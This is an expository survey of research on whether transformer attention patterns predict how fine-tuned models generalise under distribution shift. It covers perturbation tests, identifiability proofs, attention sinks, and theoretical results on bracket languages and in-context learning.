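# Whether attention patterns are valid diagnostics of generalisation in fine-tuned models

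## Attention weights, fine-tuning and distribution shift

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, processes text by letting each part of its input draw on other parts. Attention weights record how much each part draws on each of the others. Researchers can display these weights as a heat map over a sentence or an image, which makes them one of the most popular ways of looking inside a model. The model is often fine-tuned, meaning that a developer has trained a pretrained model further on a narrower dataset. An observer may conclude from high attention to the instructions that the model will keep following them when the prompts change, or suspect from low attention that it has learned to ignore them. Researchers disagree about whether attention patterns support such conclusions about how a fine-tuned model will behave on data unlike its training data.

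At release, a developer usually has plenty of data that resemble the training set and little or none that resemble what users will eventually send. A measurement on familiar data that predicted behaviour on unfamiliar data would therefore be very useful. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, compare such a prediction to the engineering tolerances of a well-understood instrument, which specify the conditions under which it may fail. A misleading measurement would do harm, since a developer could release a brittle model believing it to be robust.

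### How attention works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. The attention part has several attention heads working in parallel, each with its own learned matrices.

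For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector. Roughly, the query represents what the token is looking for, the key what it offers to others, and the value what it passes on if another token reads from it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ),  output = AV

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and dₖ is the length of a key vector. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total for its row, so the weights in a row are positive and sum to 1. If a token can attend to only two others, with scores of 2 and 0, the weights are e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 and 0.12. The head's output for that token is then 0.88 times the first token's value vector plus 0.12 times the second's. In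 models that generate text, a mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones.

The full table A is the head's attention pattern on that input. Each row sums to 1, so a weight is a share of the total, and a token can lose attention simply because another token has gained it. The head's output also depends on the value vectors, so a large weight on a very small value vector contributes almost nothing.

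### Measuring attention to an instruction

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, define the attention that an instruction receives, for one head and one reading position i, as

ψᵢ = Σ Aᵢⱼ, summed over every position j in the instruction.

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 of these values for each reading position, or 307,200 for a 300-token answer. Any single figure for "instruction attention" therefore depends on which heads, layers and positions researchers include and how they average the values.

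Researchers make these choices differently. Guardieiro and colleagues plot attention at the last input token, averaged across heads. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) use all the heads in the last four layers at every step of the answer. For each head, they find the smallest set of tokens that together hold half the attention and calculate what fraction of that set belongs to the constraints in the prompt. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) study models that control robots. They divide attention by the number of tokens and average over heads, layers and reading positions, but they have to take the reading at a different component in each model. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), also on robot control, counts only the instruction tokens that appear in no other instruction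 for the same scene.

Averaging attention weights across heads can hide large differences between them. If one head out of 32 gives the instruction 90% of its attention and the other 31 give it 2% each, the mean is just under 5%. A layer in which all 32 heads give it 5% has nearly the same mean, though it may work very differently.

A more basic problem is that raw attention shares depend on prompt length. If a head spreads its attention evenly over every token it can attend to, a 20-token instruction gets 10% of the attention at the last position of a 200-token prompt but 2% in a 1,000-token prompt, even though the head behaves the same way in both. Raw shares are therefore not comparable across prompts of different lengths, or even across one answer, because each new token adds to what the head can attend to.

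The obvious correction is to divide the observed share by the share under uniform attention. A reading of 6% in the 1,000-token prompt is then 3 times the uniform share, while 10% in the 200-token prompt is equal to it. Qi and colleagues make a correction of this type, dividing their count by the constraints' share of the context. This helps, but uniform attention is a crude baseline because many heads put much of their weight on a few uninformative tokens, known as attention sinks.

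### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. For each prompt x with a reference answer y*, training lowers −log π(y* | x), where π(y* | x) is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For comparison, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant of RL in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average.

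Either method can update all of a model's weights or only a small add-on. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual add-on, the low-rank adapter. This approach freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers to learn instead of 16.8 million.

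Hu and colleagues applied their adapters only to the attention matrices, and many others followed them. But in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, adapters on the MLPs alone clearly outperformed adapters on attention alone, with about the same number of trainable parameters (0.24 billion against 0.25 billion). Adding attention adapters to the MLP ones brought no further gain. So a model can learn much of a new task without any direct change to the matrices that produce its attention patterns. The patterns may still shift, because queries and keys depend on vectors that earlier MLPs have altered. A change in attention after fine-tuning may therefore be a side effect of learning in the MLPs.

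### Kinds of distribution shift

Data drawn from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Data that differ from the training data in some stated way are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the change from ID to OOD data is a distribution shift. The type of shift matters because a model can cope with one and fail badly on another.

Some shifts change the wording of the instruction but not the task. Lin and colleagues trained models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them with prompts that renamed the commands as numbers or letters. Other shifts change a rule, as in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which used a card game in which the player must combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, as stated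 in the prompt. In the text version of the game, further SFT cut success under the new rule from 11.5% to 3.4%, while RL raised it to 15.0%.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as clear evidence that SFT memorises and RL generalises, which seems too strong. Lin and colleagues trace much of the failure to training on one fixed prompt. They also test a shift to harder tasks, from a 6×6 Sokoban grid with one box to a 10×10 grid with two, or from four cards to five.

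The widest shift is to a new domain. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on worked solutions to mathematics problems and tested them on code, science, instruction following and safety. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model had gained little on some of the other tests and had got worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding benchmark and from 44.1% to 63.3% on a science one. It also followed instructions better than before fine-tuning, but was less resistant to harmful requests. Anyone using attention patterns to forecast generalisation therefore needs to specify the shift and the amount of training.

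### Two measures of robustness

Robustness is how much of its in-distribution (ID) performance a model keeps under a distribution shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple case to show that out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy alone does not capture this. One model scores 0.80 on the standard test and 0.75 on the shifted one, while another scores 0.90 and 0.76. The second model has the higher OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

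One remedy is to divide OOD accuracy by ID accuracy, which gives 0.94 and 0.84 for that pair. Taori and colleagues prefer a residual. They fit a baseline β to many ordinary models, which predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, and define effective robustness as

ρ = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy).

A positive ρ means that the model does better under the shift than other models with its ID accuracy would lead one to expect. The ratio and the residual can disagree, as in this invented pair:

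| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Ratio | Baseline prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.58 | +0.02 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.03 |

Model B keeps a larger fraction of its accuracy, but not as large a fraction as models of its standard normally keep.

In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) trained small image models to copy a teacher model's attention patterns and tested whether runs that trained for longer were more robust. The correlation between robustness and training time was +0.98 when robustness was measured as a ratio, but between −0.56 and −0.85 when it was measured as a residual, depending on which models supplied the baseline. Longer training improved OOD accuracy, but by less than expected from the gain in ID accuracy. The two measures always rank models with equal ID accuracy the same way, so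 it is safest to compare models at matched ID accuracy.

Another weakness of the residual is that it depends on the choice of baseline. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that a straight line fits very well across many image models once both axes are rescaled. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that the relation stays curved when the data contain spurious correlations, meaning features that happen to accompany the right answer. Narrow fine-tuning data are likely to contain many of these. The residual can also change during fine-tuning. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) finds that models pretrained on larger datasets showed effective robustness partway through fine-tuning and lost it by the end.

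### Prediction, causation and explanation

People who call attention "informative" may mean that it predicts how a model will generalise, that it causes the model to generalise that way, or that it explains a particular output. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

Suppose a firm fine-tunes forty copies of a model to sort customer emails, and varies how many wordings of the instruction each copy sees in training. The copies trained on many wordings have high instruction attention on familiar emails and handle new wordings well, while those trained on one wording have low instruction attention and handle new wordings poorly. Attention then has predictive validity, because the firm could use it alone to rank a forty-first copy, made the same way, and would usually be right.

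Then an engineer raises the instruction attention in a poor copy to the level of the good ones. The copy does not improve, because its later layers never learned what the other wordings mean. When the engineer lowers the attention in a good copy, its behaviour stays the same, because a small weight was enough to pass the instruction to later layers. Variety in the training data produced both the attention and the robustness, and changing the attention alone does not change the behaviour, so the attention pattern lacks causal validity as a diagnostic.

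The explanatory claim concerns a single output, for example that a copy filed one email under "refunds" because of that word in the instruction. Even if more attention did make the copies more robust on average, the copy might have filed this email there because the customer wrote "money back". Kadem and Zheng call an explanation plausible if it makes sense to a human reader and faithful if it reflects what the model actually used, and an attention map can easily be plausible without being faithful.

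Researchers disagree about how much the predictive claim is worth on its own. Kadem and Zheng regard observed attention as a source of hypotheses that only intervention can confirm. Li and colleagues treat forecasting as a goal in its own right, and argue that a pattern can reveal the rule a model has learned even if the model doesn't use that pattern to carry out the rule. Both positions are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. A correlation is enough for a firm that only wants to screen its forty-first copy. If the firm starts training copies to have high instruction attention in the hope of making them robust, it is relying on the causal claim, and in this example the copies would have high instruction attention but would not be robust.

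## Perturbation tests on single predictions

Researchers first tested whether attention weights explain a model's output. If a high weight on a word explains the output, moving that weight to other words should change the output. Three papers tested this in 2019 on small text classifiers of a type that transformers have since replaced. They disagreed about what the results meant.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

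In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models built around a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, with one weight per word, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Only that final layer separates attention from the output, so attention has a better chance of explaining predictions than in a transformer with hundreds of heads.

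They first compared the attention weights with two direct measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input, and the other was the change in output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, which means they ranked roughly 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On newsgroup posts, τ was as low as 0.08 for one of the two classes. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately, τ on the film reviews rose to about 0.65.

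A long review contains many irrelevant words whose ranking by importance is meaningless, and these could lower τ artificially. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but gradients and deletion agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, and noise alone would not explain that difference.

In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace held the word vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words, 100 times for each text. In one negative film review, the model's attention fell mainly on "waste" and its output was 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights changed that output by a median of 0.006. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For the same review, the search found weights centred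 on "was", and the output was still 0.01. Many texts in every dataset had adversarial weights.

The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When the model had found signs of diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed its output a lot, probably because the diagnosis depends almost entirely on a few words and shuffling moves attention away from them.

These experiments show that, with the word vectors held fixed, many predictions barely depend on which words get the attention weight. They do not show that the model would ever produce the alternative weights itself, and Jain and Wallace concede that those weights might be very unlikely under its attention layer.

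### Erasing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran a different test on classifiers with five or ten possible answers. Their main model gives attention weights to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and they changed weights only in the last attention layer. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the decision changed. Without the rescaling, the averaged vector would have shrunk to a size that never occurred in training.

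In 12.2% of IMDb reviews and 7.6% to 8.9% of texts from three other datasets, erasing the sentence with the most attention changed the model's decision but erasing a random sentence did not. In 84% to 90% of cases, neither erasure changed the decision, although most texts had ten sentences or fewer.

Redundancy partly explains this. If four sentences of a question mention football, a classifier can still label the question as sports when any one of them is removed. Kadem and Zheng describe the same problem for model components. When two components do the same job, removing either has little effect, but removing both has a large effect. So if erasing an item doesn't change the prediction, that doesn't prove the item was irrelevant.

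To get round this, Serrano and Smith erased items one after another until the decision flipped, and compared several orders of erasure. A good ranking of importance should flip the decision after few erasures. Ranking by attention usually took fewer erasures than a random order, but ranking by gradient often took fewer still. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking flipped the decision sooner than the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. This is stronger evidence against attention than the single erasures, because redundancy raises the number of erasures needed under every ranking, and the gradient ranking still tended to need fewer.

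The encoder made a large difference. Flips often came very late with a recurrent encoder, which can spread information across the whole text, and sooner with an encoder that mixes only neighbouring words. With no encoder, attention ranked words about as well as gradients or better, which fits the rise in τ that Jain and Wallace saw with their word-by-word encoder.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the adversarial search. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, whereas the search chose new weights freely for each text. For an average IMDb review of 179 words, the search could adjust 179 weights to produce a single output. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

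*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) first tested whether its tasks needed attention by freezing the attention weights at uniform values, retraining the models and comparing F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. On two news-sorting tasks F1 barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. The paper dropped both tasks because shuffling weights that a model can do without would reveal little about attention in general. Consistent with this, *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found over a wider range of tasks that attention weights track importance measures where the prediction depends on attention, but not where attention merely acts as a gate.

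They then trained whole adversarial models, which had to produce their unusual weights by the normal route on every text. The training loss was

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b).

The first term is the gap between the adversary's predictions and those of the original model, and the second is the divergence between their attention weights. A larger λ pushes the attention further from the original. Finally, they tested whether each model's weights were useful elsewhere by giving them to a simple network that processes each word in isolation and training that network on the same task.

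The table gives F1 on four datasets, with λ = 0.001 for the adversary. SST consists of short sentences from film reviews, and the anemia task is to tell chronic from acute cases.

| Dataset | Original model | Uniform attention | Adversary | Simple network, original weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
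| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On IMDb, the adversary matched the original model's score with attention weights that were almost as different as possible (0.615 out of a maximum of 0.693). So even a properly trained model can reach the same predictions with very different weights. But the adversary's weights worked poorly in the simple network, while the original model's weights worked better than those the simple network learned itself. The adversary's recurrent encoder had probably moved the useful information onto unlikely words, where a network that processes each word separately cannot use it. Anemia is an exception, perhaps because a few highly informative words limited how much the adversary could change.

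Ordinary training does tend to put attention weight on informative words, as the simple network shows, but the model may not have needed those weights to reach its answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their adversarial models should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account of a prediction, though they think a merely plausible account can still be useful. That seems too generous for diagnosing a model, because a developer wants to know what the model relies on, and a plausible attention map can hide a shortcut. *Order in the Court* (2021) records a later objection, that researchers who want faithful importance scores already have methods designed to produce them and need not use attention.

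### Tests on current language models

Erasure is harder to interpret in a large language model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that such a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. If a user supplies an encyclopedia article and asks for the capital of France, erasing the article will not change the answer. That can count as evidence against any explanation that highlighted the article. A changed output is less clear evidence that the erased words were important, because the model may refuse to answer just because text with missing words looks so odd.

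Two observational studies from 2026 reach different conclusions. *The Power of Order* (2026) examines a model that answers a question about a table correctly but gets it wrong when the table is reordered. In the middle layers, attention from the answer to the relevant name fell by more than a factor of four, and attention to the correct figure by more than a factor of three. The attention maps fit the error well, but they come from one worked example, and the reordering changed much besides attention.

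*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied. Attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 either way. These averages are taken over heads and layers, so they could hide a few heads that behaved differently. The paper treats attention weights as a signal of how information is routed, which does not establish that the model uses that information. Intervention results give some support to doubts about attention as a diagnostic. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised attention to chosen tokens in small language models, with little or no benefit.

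### Different weights, same output

This is partly because a head's output is a weighted sum, and different weights can give the same sum. Suppose each value vector were a single number, and three tokens had the values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an output of 1.0, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token has the most weight in the first heat map and the least in the second, but later layers receive the same number.

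Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this is a general property of attention heads on long inputs. Let T be a matrix with one row per token, holding the vector that the head would pass on if it read only that token. A row of weights a then produces the output aT. If there are n tokens and the head's value vectors have d dimensions, the rank of T is at most d, so when n is larger than d some rows depend on others. There are then at least n − d independent directions ã for which ãT = 0, and

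(a + ã)T = aT.

The new weights must still sum to 1, which rules out at most one direction. They must also stay positive, and they will if the change is small enough, because softmax weights all start above zero. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, has d = 64. On a 512-token input, each row of weights in a BERT head can therefore change in at least 512 − 64 − 1 = 447 independent directions without affecting the output.

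The theorem does not establish how far the weights can move. If a head gives almost all its weight to one token, most of the other weights are near zero and can barely be lowered. To see how much this matters in practice, Brunner and colleagues subtracted from BERT's weights the part that has no effect, and called the rest effective attention. Raw and effective attention are the same for inputs of fewer than 64 tokens, and the correlation between them fell as inputs grew towards 128. Prompts today are often thousands of tokens long.

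*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) narrows the result by counting only alternative weights that the head could produce from its own queries and keys. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar complaint about unconstrained adversarial search. This restriction leaves fewer alternatives, but an unchanged output still doesn't show which pattern produced it.

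### The vectors behind the weights

Even when the attention weights are unique, a head's output also depends on the vectors they multiply. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) write the output as a sum of terms αf(x), where α is the weight on a token and f(x) is the vector the head computes from that token. They measure the token's contribution by the length of its term, ‖αf(x)‖. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.05 on a vector of length 4 contributes 0.2. A heat map of the weights would show the first token as twelve times as important as the second, though it contributes less than a third as much.

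Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT's input includes a separator token that marks the end of each paragraph, and earlier studies had found surprisingly heavy attention to it. Kobayashi and colleagues found that heads tended to take shorter vectors from the separator when they gave it larger weights (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. BERT also seems to discount common words by giving them shorter vectors, and hardly at all by giving them smaller weights.

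For ordinary tokens, the correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.06. Weights are therefore less misleading for the words of an instruction than for separators and punctuation. Vector lengths still varied by about 22% around each head's average, however. Length is also an imperfect measure, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out.

### Attention sinks

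In language models, the largest distortion usually comes from attention sinks. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so when the head has nothing relevant to read, much of the weight often goes to a sink. *Surgery* (2026) notes that the sink is most often the first token but can be anywhere, and that its strength varies between heads. For example, in one version of Llama 3, the sink is strong in the first head of layer 32 and weak in the first head of layer 1.

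*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) traces the first token's large attention weight to the direction of its key vector. The key is short, but it points in much the same direction as other tokens' queries, which is enough to give it a high score. The token's value vector is also short. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) found it to be 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical value vector in five open-weight models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families (*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*).

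*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to show that a head's output can be no longer than the sum of each attention weight times the length of its value vector. If a head puts 0.8 of its weight on a sink whose value vector has length 0.2, and the rest on tokens whose value vectors have length 1, its output is at most 0.16 + 0.2 = 0.36 long, whereas attention to ordinary tokens alone could give up to 1. The head is then close to switched off, which Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* is useful to the model because it keeps information from different tokens from mixing too much.

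However, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that a sink can hold structured, global information that affects the model's output. Mudarisov and colleagues also find that the sink's value vector points in a slightly different direction from those of other tokens. Deleting the sink from the calculation could therefore discard something the model uses.

Sinks can distort measurements of instruction attention. When a prompt begins with the instruction and the researcher counts the first token as part of it, most of the measured attention may be sink. Excluding that token does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a head gives 80% of its weight to the sink and 10% to the instruction, and after fine-tuning gives them 60% and 20%. Instruction attention has doubled, but the instruction still gets half of the weight outside the sink, so the head does not favour it over other tokens any more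 than before.

Dangal and Shakya encountered an attention sink while measuring how attention fades with distance. In a small LLaMA model, attention to a token 95 positions back was about 13% of its level at 5 positions. At 100 positions it jumped to about 367% because they had sampled the first token. They excluded that distance from the analysis.

### Mixed tokens in later layers

A heat map labels each position with its input word, but after the first layer, the vector at that position also contains information from other words. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to BERT's vector at each position. The original word's median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, another word contributed the most at 30% of positions.

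The labels are still meaningful, since a simple linear mapping could recover the original word from 93% of the vectors in the last layer, even though most of the content at each position comes from elsewhere. But a late head that attends to the position of "refund" may be drawing on information that position has gathered from the rest of the sentence. This probably also explains why attention worked best as an explanation in the 2019 classifiers that had no encoder to mix the words.

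Mixing can also make attention to an instruction understate the instruction's influence. Suppose a prompt starts with "answer in French". The early layers can copy this requirement into later tokens, and the late heads that produce the answer can then read it from those tokens. Attention to the instruction itself could be close to zero in the late layers even though the instruction affected every word of the answer. A measure taken only from the last few layers, like that of Qi and colleagues, is especially prone to this error.

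### From explaining outputs to forecasting behaviour

Perturbation tests don't rule out using attention patterns to forecast generalisation. A perturbation test holds the model fixed and measures how one output changes when the attention weights change, whereas a forecast compares many inputs or many models, as with the forty email sorters.

If training arrives at similar attention weights each time, it would also matter less for a forecast that different weights can give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of their model that differed only in the random seed. The copies had similar attention on SST, but their attention varied widely on summaries of patients without diabetes. A difference in attention between two fine-tuned models is therefore meaningful only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same training recipe.

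The adversarial models pose a harder problem for forecasting generalisation. On IMDb, two models had almost the same score but almost opposite attention, so a good score on familiar data does not imply any particular attention pattern. Perhaps the model that put its weight on odd words would have done worse on a different kind of review, and its attention would then have been a useful warning sign. The 2019 experiments cannot show whether this is true, because they tested every model on data similar to its training data.

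## Proofs about attention patterns and generalisation

A proof can cover every model of a given design, including how those models behave far from the training data, whereas experiments can only examine trained models. However, the design has to be simple enough to analyse. For one simple task, a transformer can generalise perfectly with almost any attention pattern, but in other simplified transformers, the attention weights determine the error on unfamiliar data.

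### Bracket languages

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied Dyck languages, which consist of correctly balanced brackets of several types. For example, "[()]" is correctly balanced but "([)]" is not. They capped the depth, which is the number of brackets still open at any point in the string. The model reads the start of a string and predicts the next bracket. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open.

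A programmer would match brackets with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its closing bracket appears. A transformer can do something similar with a head that attends to the most recent unclosed bracket. Earlier researchers had built such a transformer by hand and seen stack-like patterns in trained models. The pattern is easy to read from a heat map, so it looks like good evidence that a model has learned the rule.

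Wen and colleagues worked out which attention patterns a perfect model can have. They assume two layers, the first of which passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. The model must also make optimal predictions for strings of every length. Under some minor conditions, its second-layer attention scores s (before the softmax) must then satisfy

s(r, opening bracket) − s(r, its partner) = c, for every closing bracket r that reads the pair.

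The constant c can differ from pair to pair. This balance condition is also sufficient if the rest of the model is built suitably.

The proof works by inserting extra matched pairs into a string. A complete pair such as "()" has no bearing on what may come next. Suppose that each pair still adds a small vector u to the head's output, and that v is the contribution of everything else. The layer rescales its output to a fixed length, so after β extra pairs it passes on

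(v + βu) / ‖v + βu‖.

The vector v encodes which bracket is still open. If v has length 1 and u has length 0.01, ten pairs add only 0.1, but 10,000 pairs add 100, which far outweighs v. A model that is right at every length therefore needs u to be exactly zero, so the two brackets in a pair must cancel out. They can do so for every reader r only if the difference between their scores is always the same.

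Real training uses strings of limited length and stops short of the optimum. For that case, Wen and colleagues prove a weaker version in which each pair may contribute a little, up to a limit proportional to 1/N for strings of length N.

### Solving the task with uniform attention

The balance condition allows a huge range of attention patterns, from the stack-like one to uniform attention, where every score is zero and the condition holds automatically.

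A model with uniform attention can solve the task by doing all the computation in its value vectors and MLPs. In the first layer, each opening bracket contributes +1 and each closing bracket −1, which gives the depth once the model has corrected for the length of the string. In the second layer, each opening bracket adds a vector whose direction is specific to its type and depth, and the matching closing bracket subtracts the same vector. After "[()", the vectors for the two round brackets have cancelled and only the vector for "[" is left, so the MLP can identify "]" as the only closing bracket allowed.

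Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed at uniform, and the models' accuracy was above 99% even though their attention heat maps would show nothing about brackets.

### Attention patterns in trained bracket models

Training may never produce a solution that is possible in theory, so Wen and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer models with one head per layer. The training strings had fewer than 28 brackets, of two types, nested at most four deep. Every model predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on strings of this kind, but most of the attention patterns were not stack-like.

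They then trained models from 40 random starting points and measured the difference between two attention patterns as the sum of squared differences between their attention weights. On one test string, the average difference was 2.20 for models that received position information and 2.27 for models that did not, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. Models that were about equally good at the task had attention patterns that differed almost as much as random ones.

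An attention pattern can also be easy to read but irrelevant to the model's task. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to copy its input, which it did with over 90% accuracy. Its attention head seemed to attend only to closing brackets, which doesn't help with copying. The model could copy through its residual connection, which carries each token's vector past the attention head unchanged.

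The models were much less reliable on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Models with larger violations of the balance condition tended to do worse. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty for changing a prediction when extra matched pairs appear at the start of the string. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings.

One measurable property of these models tracks generalisation, but it can't be read from a heat map because it combines attention scores with value vectors. Other researchers have used 270 trained bracket classifiers to test whether attention patterns alone can predict generalisation.

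### Attention to unfamiliar features

Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analyse a model whose error depends on attention alone. The model learns in context, meaning that it picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Each input is one of K orthogonal unit vectors, called features. A hidden rule w, which changes from prompt to prompt, gives each feature x the label w·x. The prompt shows every feature equally often with its label and ends with a query, which is a feature whose label the model has to return.

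The model is a single attention head. Deng and colleagues fix its value matrix so that it passes on labels and nothing else, which makes the prediction an average of the labels weighted by attention. Training can change only a matrix Q, which gives the score xᵀQx′ when the query x′ reads the input x. If the matching feature gets a share a of the attention and the others get shares aⱼ, the average squared error is

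(1 − a)² + Σ aⱼ².

With four features, attention of 0.97 on the right one and 0.01 on each of the others gives an error of 0.0012. Uniform attention gives an error of 0.75, which rises towards 1 as the number of features grows. A model that always answered zero would have an error of 1. Deng and colleagues describe uniform attention as no better than random guessing.

Suppose the trained model is given new features orthogonal to all the training features. Q started at zero, and each training step added only products of training features, so Q has no component in the new directions. All the attention scores are therefore zero, and the softmax gives every feature the same weight, 1/K.

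Attention can also become uniform without any new directions. Training raises the score of the matching feature to some value α and lowers each of the K − 1 other scores to −α/(K − 1), so the scores sum to zero. If a query is an equal mixture of all the training features, these scores cancel and the model again attends to everything equally. Small shifts are much less harmful, and the error stays of the same order as in training.

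In each of these cases, the model had almost perfect attention on its training data. Attention tracks the error exactly in this setting, but a developer would have to measure it on the new data to anticipate the failure. The geometry of the new features predicts the failure in advance.

Deng and colleagues also tested the theory on BERT. They rotated a third of the dimensions of its internal vectors before the last layer and measured its error at judging whether two sentences were paraphrases. In another test, they trained BERT only on fiction to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tried it on four other genres. The error rose with distance from the fiction data in three genres and stayed roughly level in travel writing. They report that the results match the theory, but this is fairly weak support for the attention mechanism because they measured error, not attention weights,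 and the theory allows error curves of different shapes depending on the direction of the shift.

### Fine-tuning on the new features

Deng and colleagues then train the model further on the new features and calculate the effect on the old ones. They assume that each new feature k overlaps with one old feature by an amount γₖ, the cosine of the angle between them, and is at right angles to the other old features.

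If fine-tuning raises the score of the correct new feature by Δ and lowers the score of a wrong one by Λ, the scores on the old data change by

+γₖ²Δ for the correct feature k, and −γₖγₙΛ for a wrong feature n.

The correct score cannot fall, because γₖ² is never negative. With overlaps of 0.8 and 0.5, the correct score rises by 0.64Δ and the wrong score falls by 0.4Λ, so fine-tuning on new data also improves performance on the old data. If the second overlap is −0.5, the wrong score rises by 0.4Λ, and the model may get worse on the old data, depending on which score rises more.

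In a simulation with two features and γ₁ = 1, performance on the old data fell when γ₂ was close to −1 and improved when γ₂ was slightly negative or positive. A developer who tracked only the correct feature's score would get no warning of the decline, because softmax weights depend on the differences between scores.

### Rare answers in the training data

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connect attention to how often each answer appears in the training data. In their model, each of L questions has K correct answers, and each answer has its own cue, a token that can appear in the prompt. About half of the prompt's tokens are cues, and the rest are context tokens that point to a wrong answer. A fixed output layer links each cue to its answer, and training changes only the attention.

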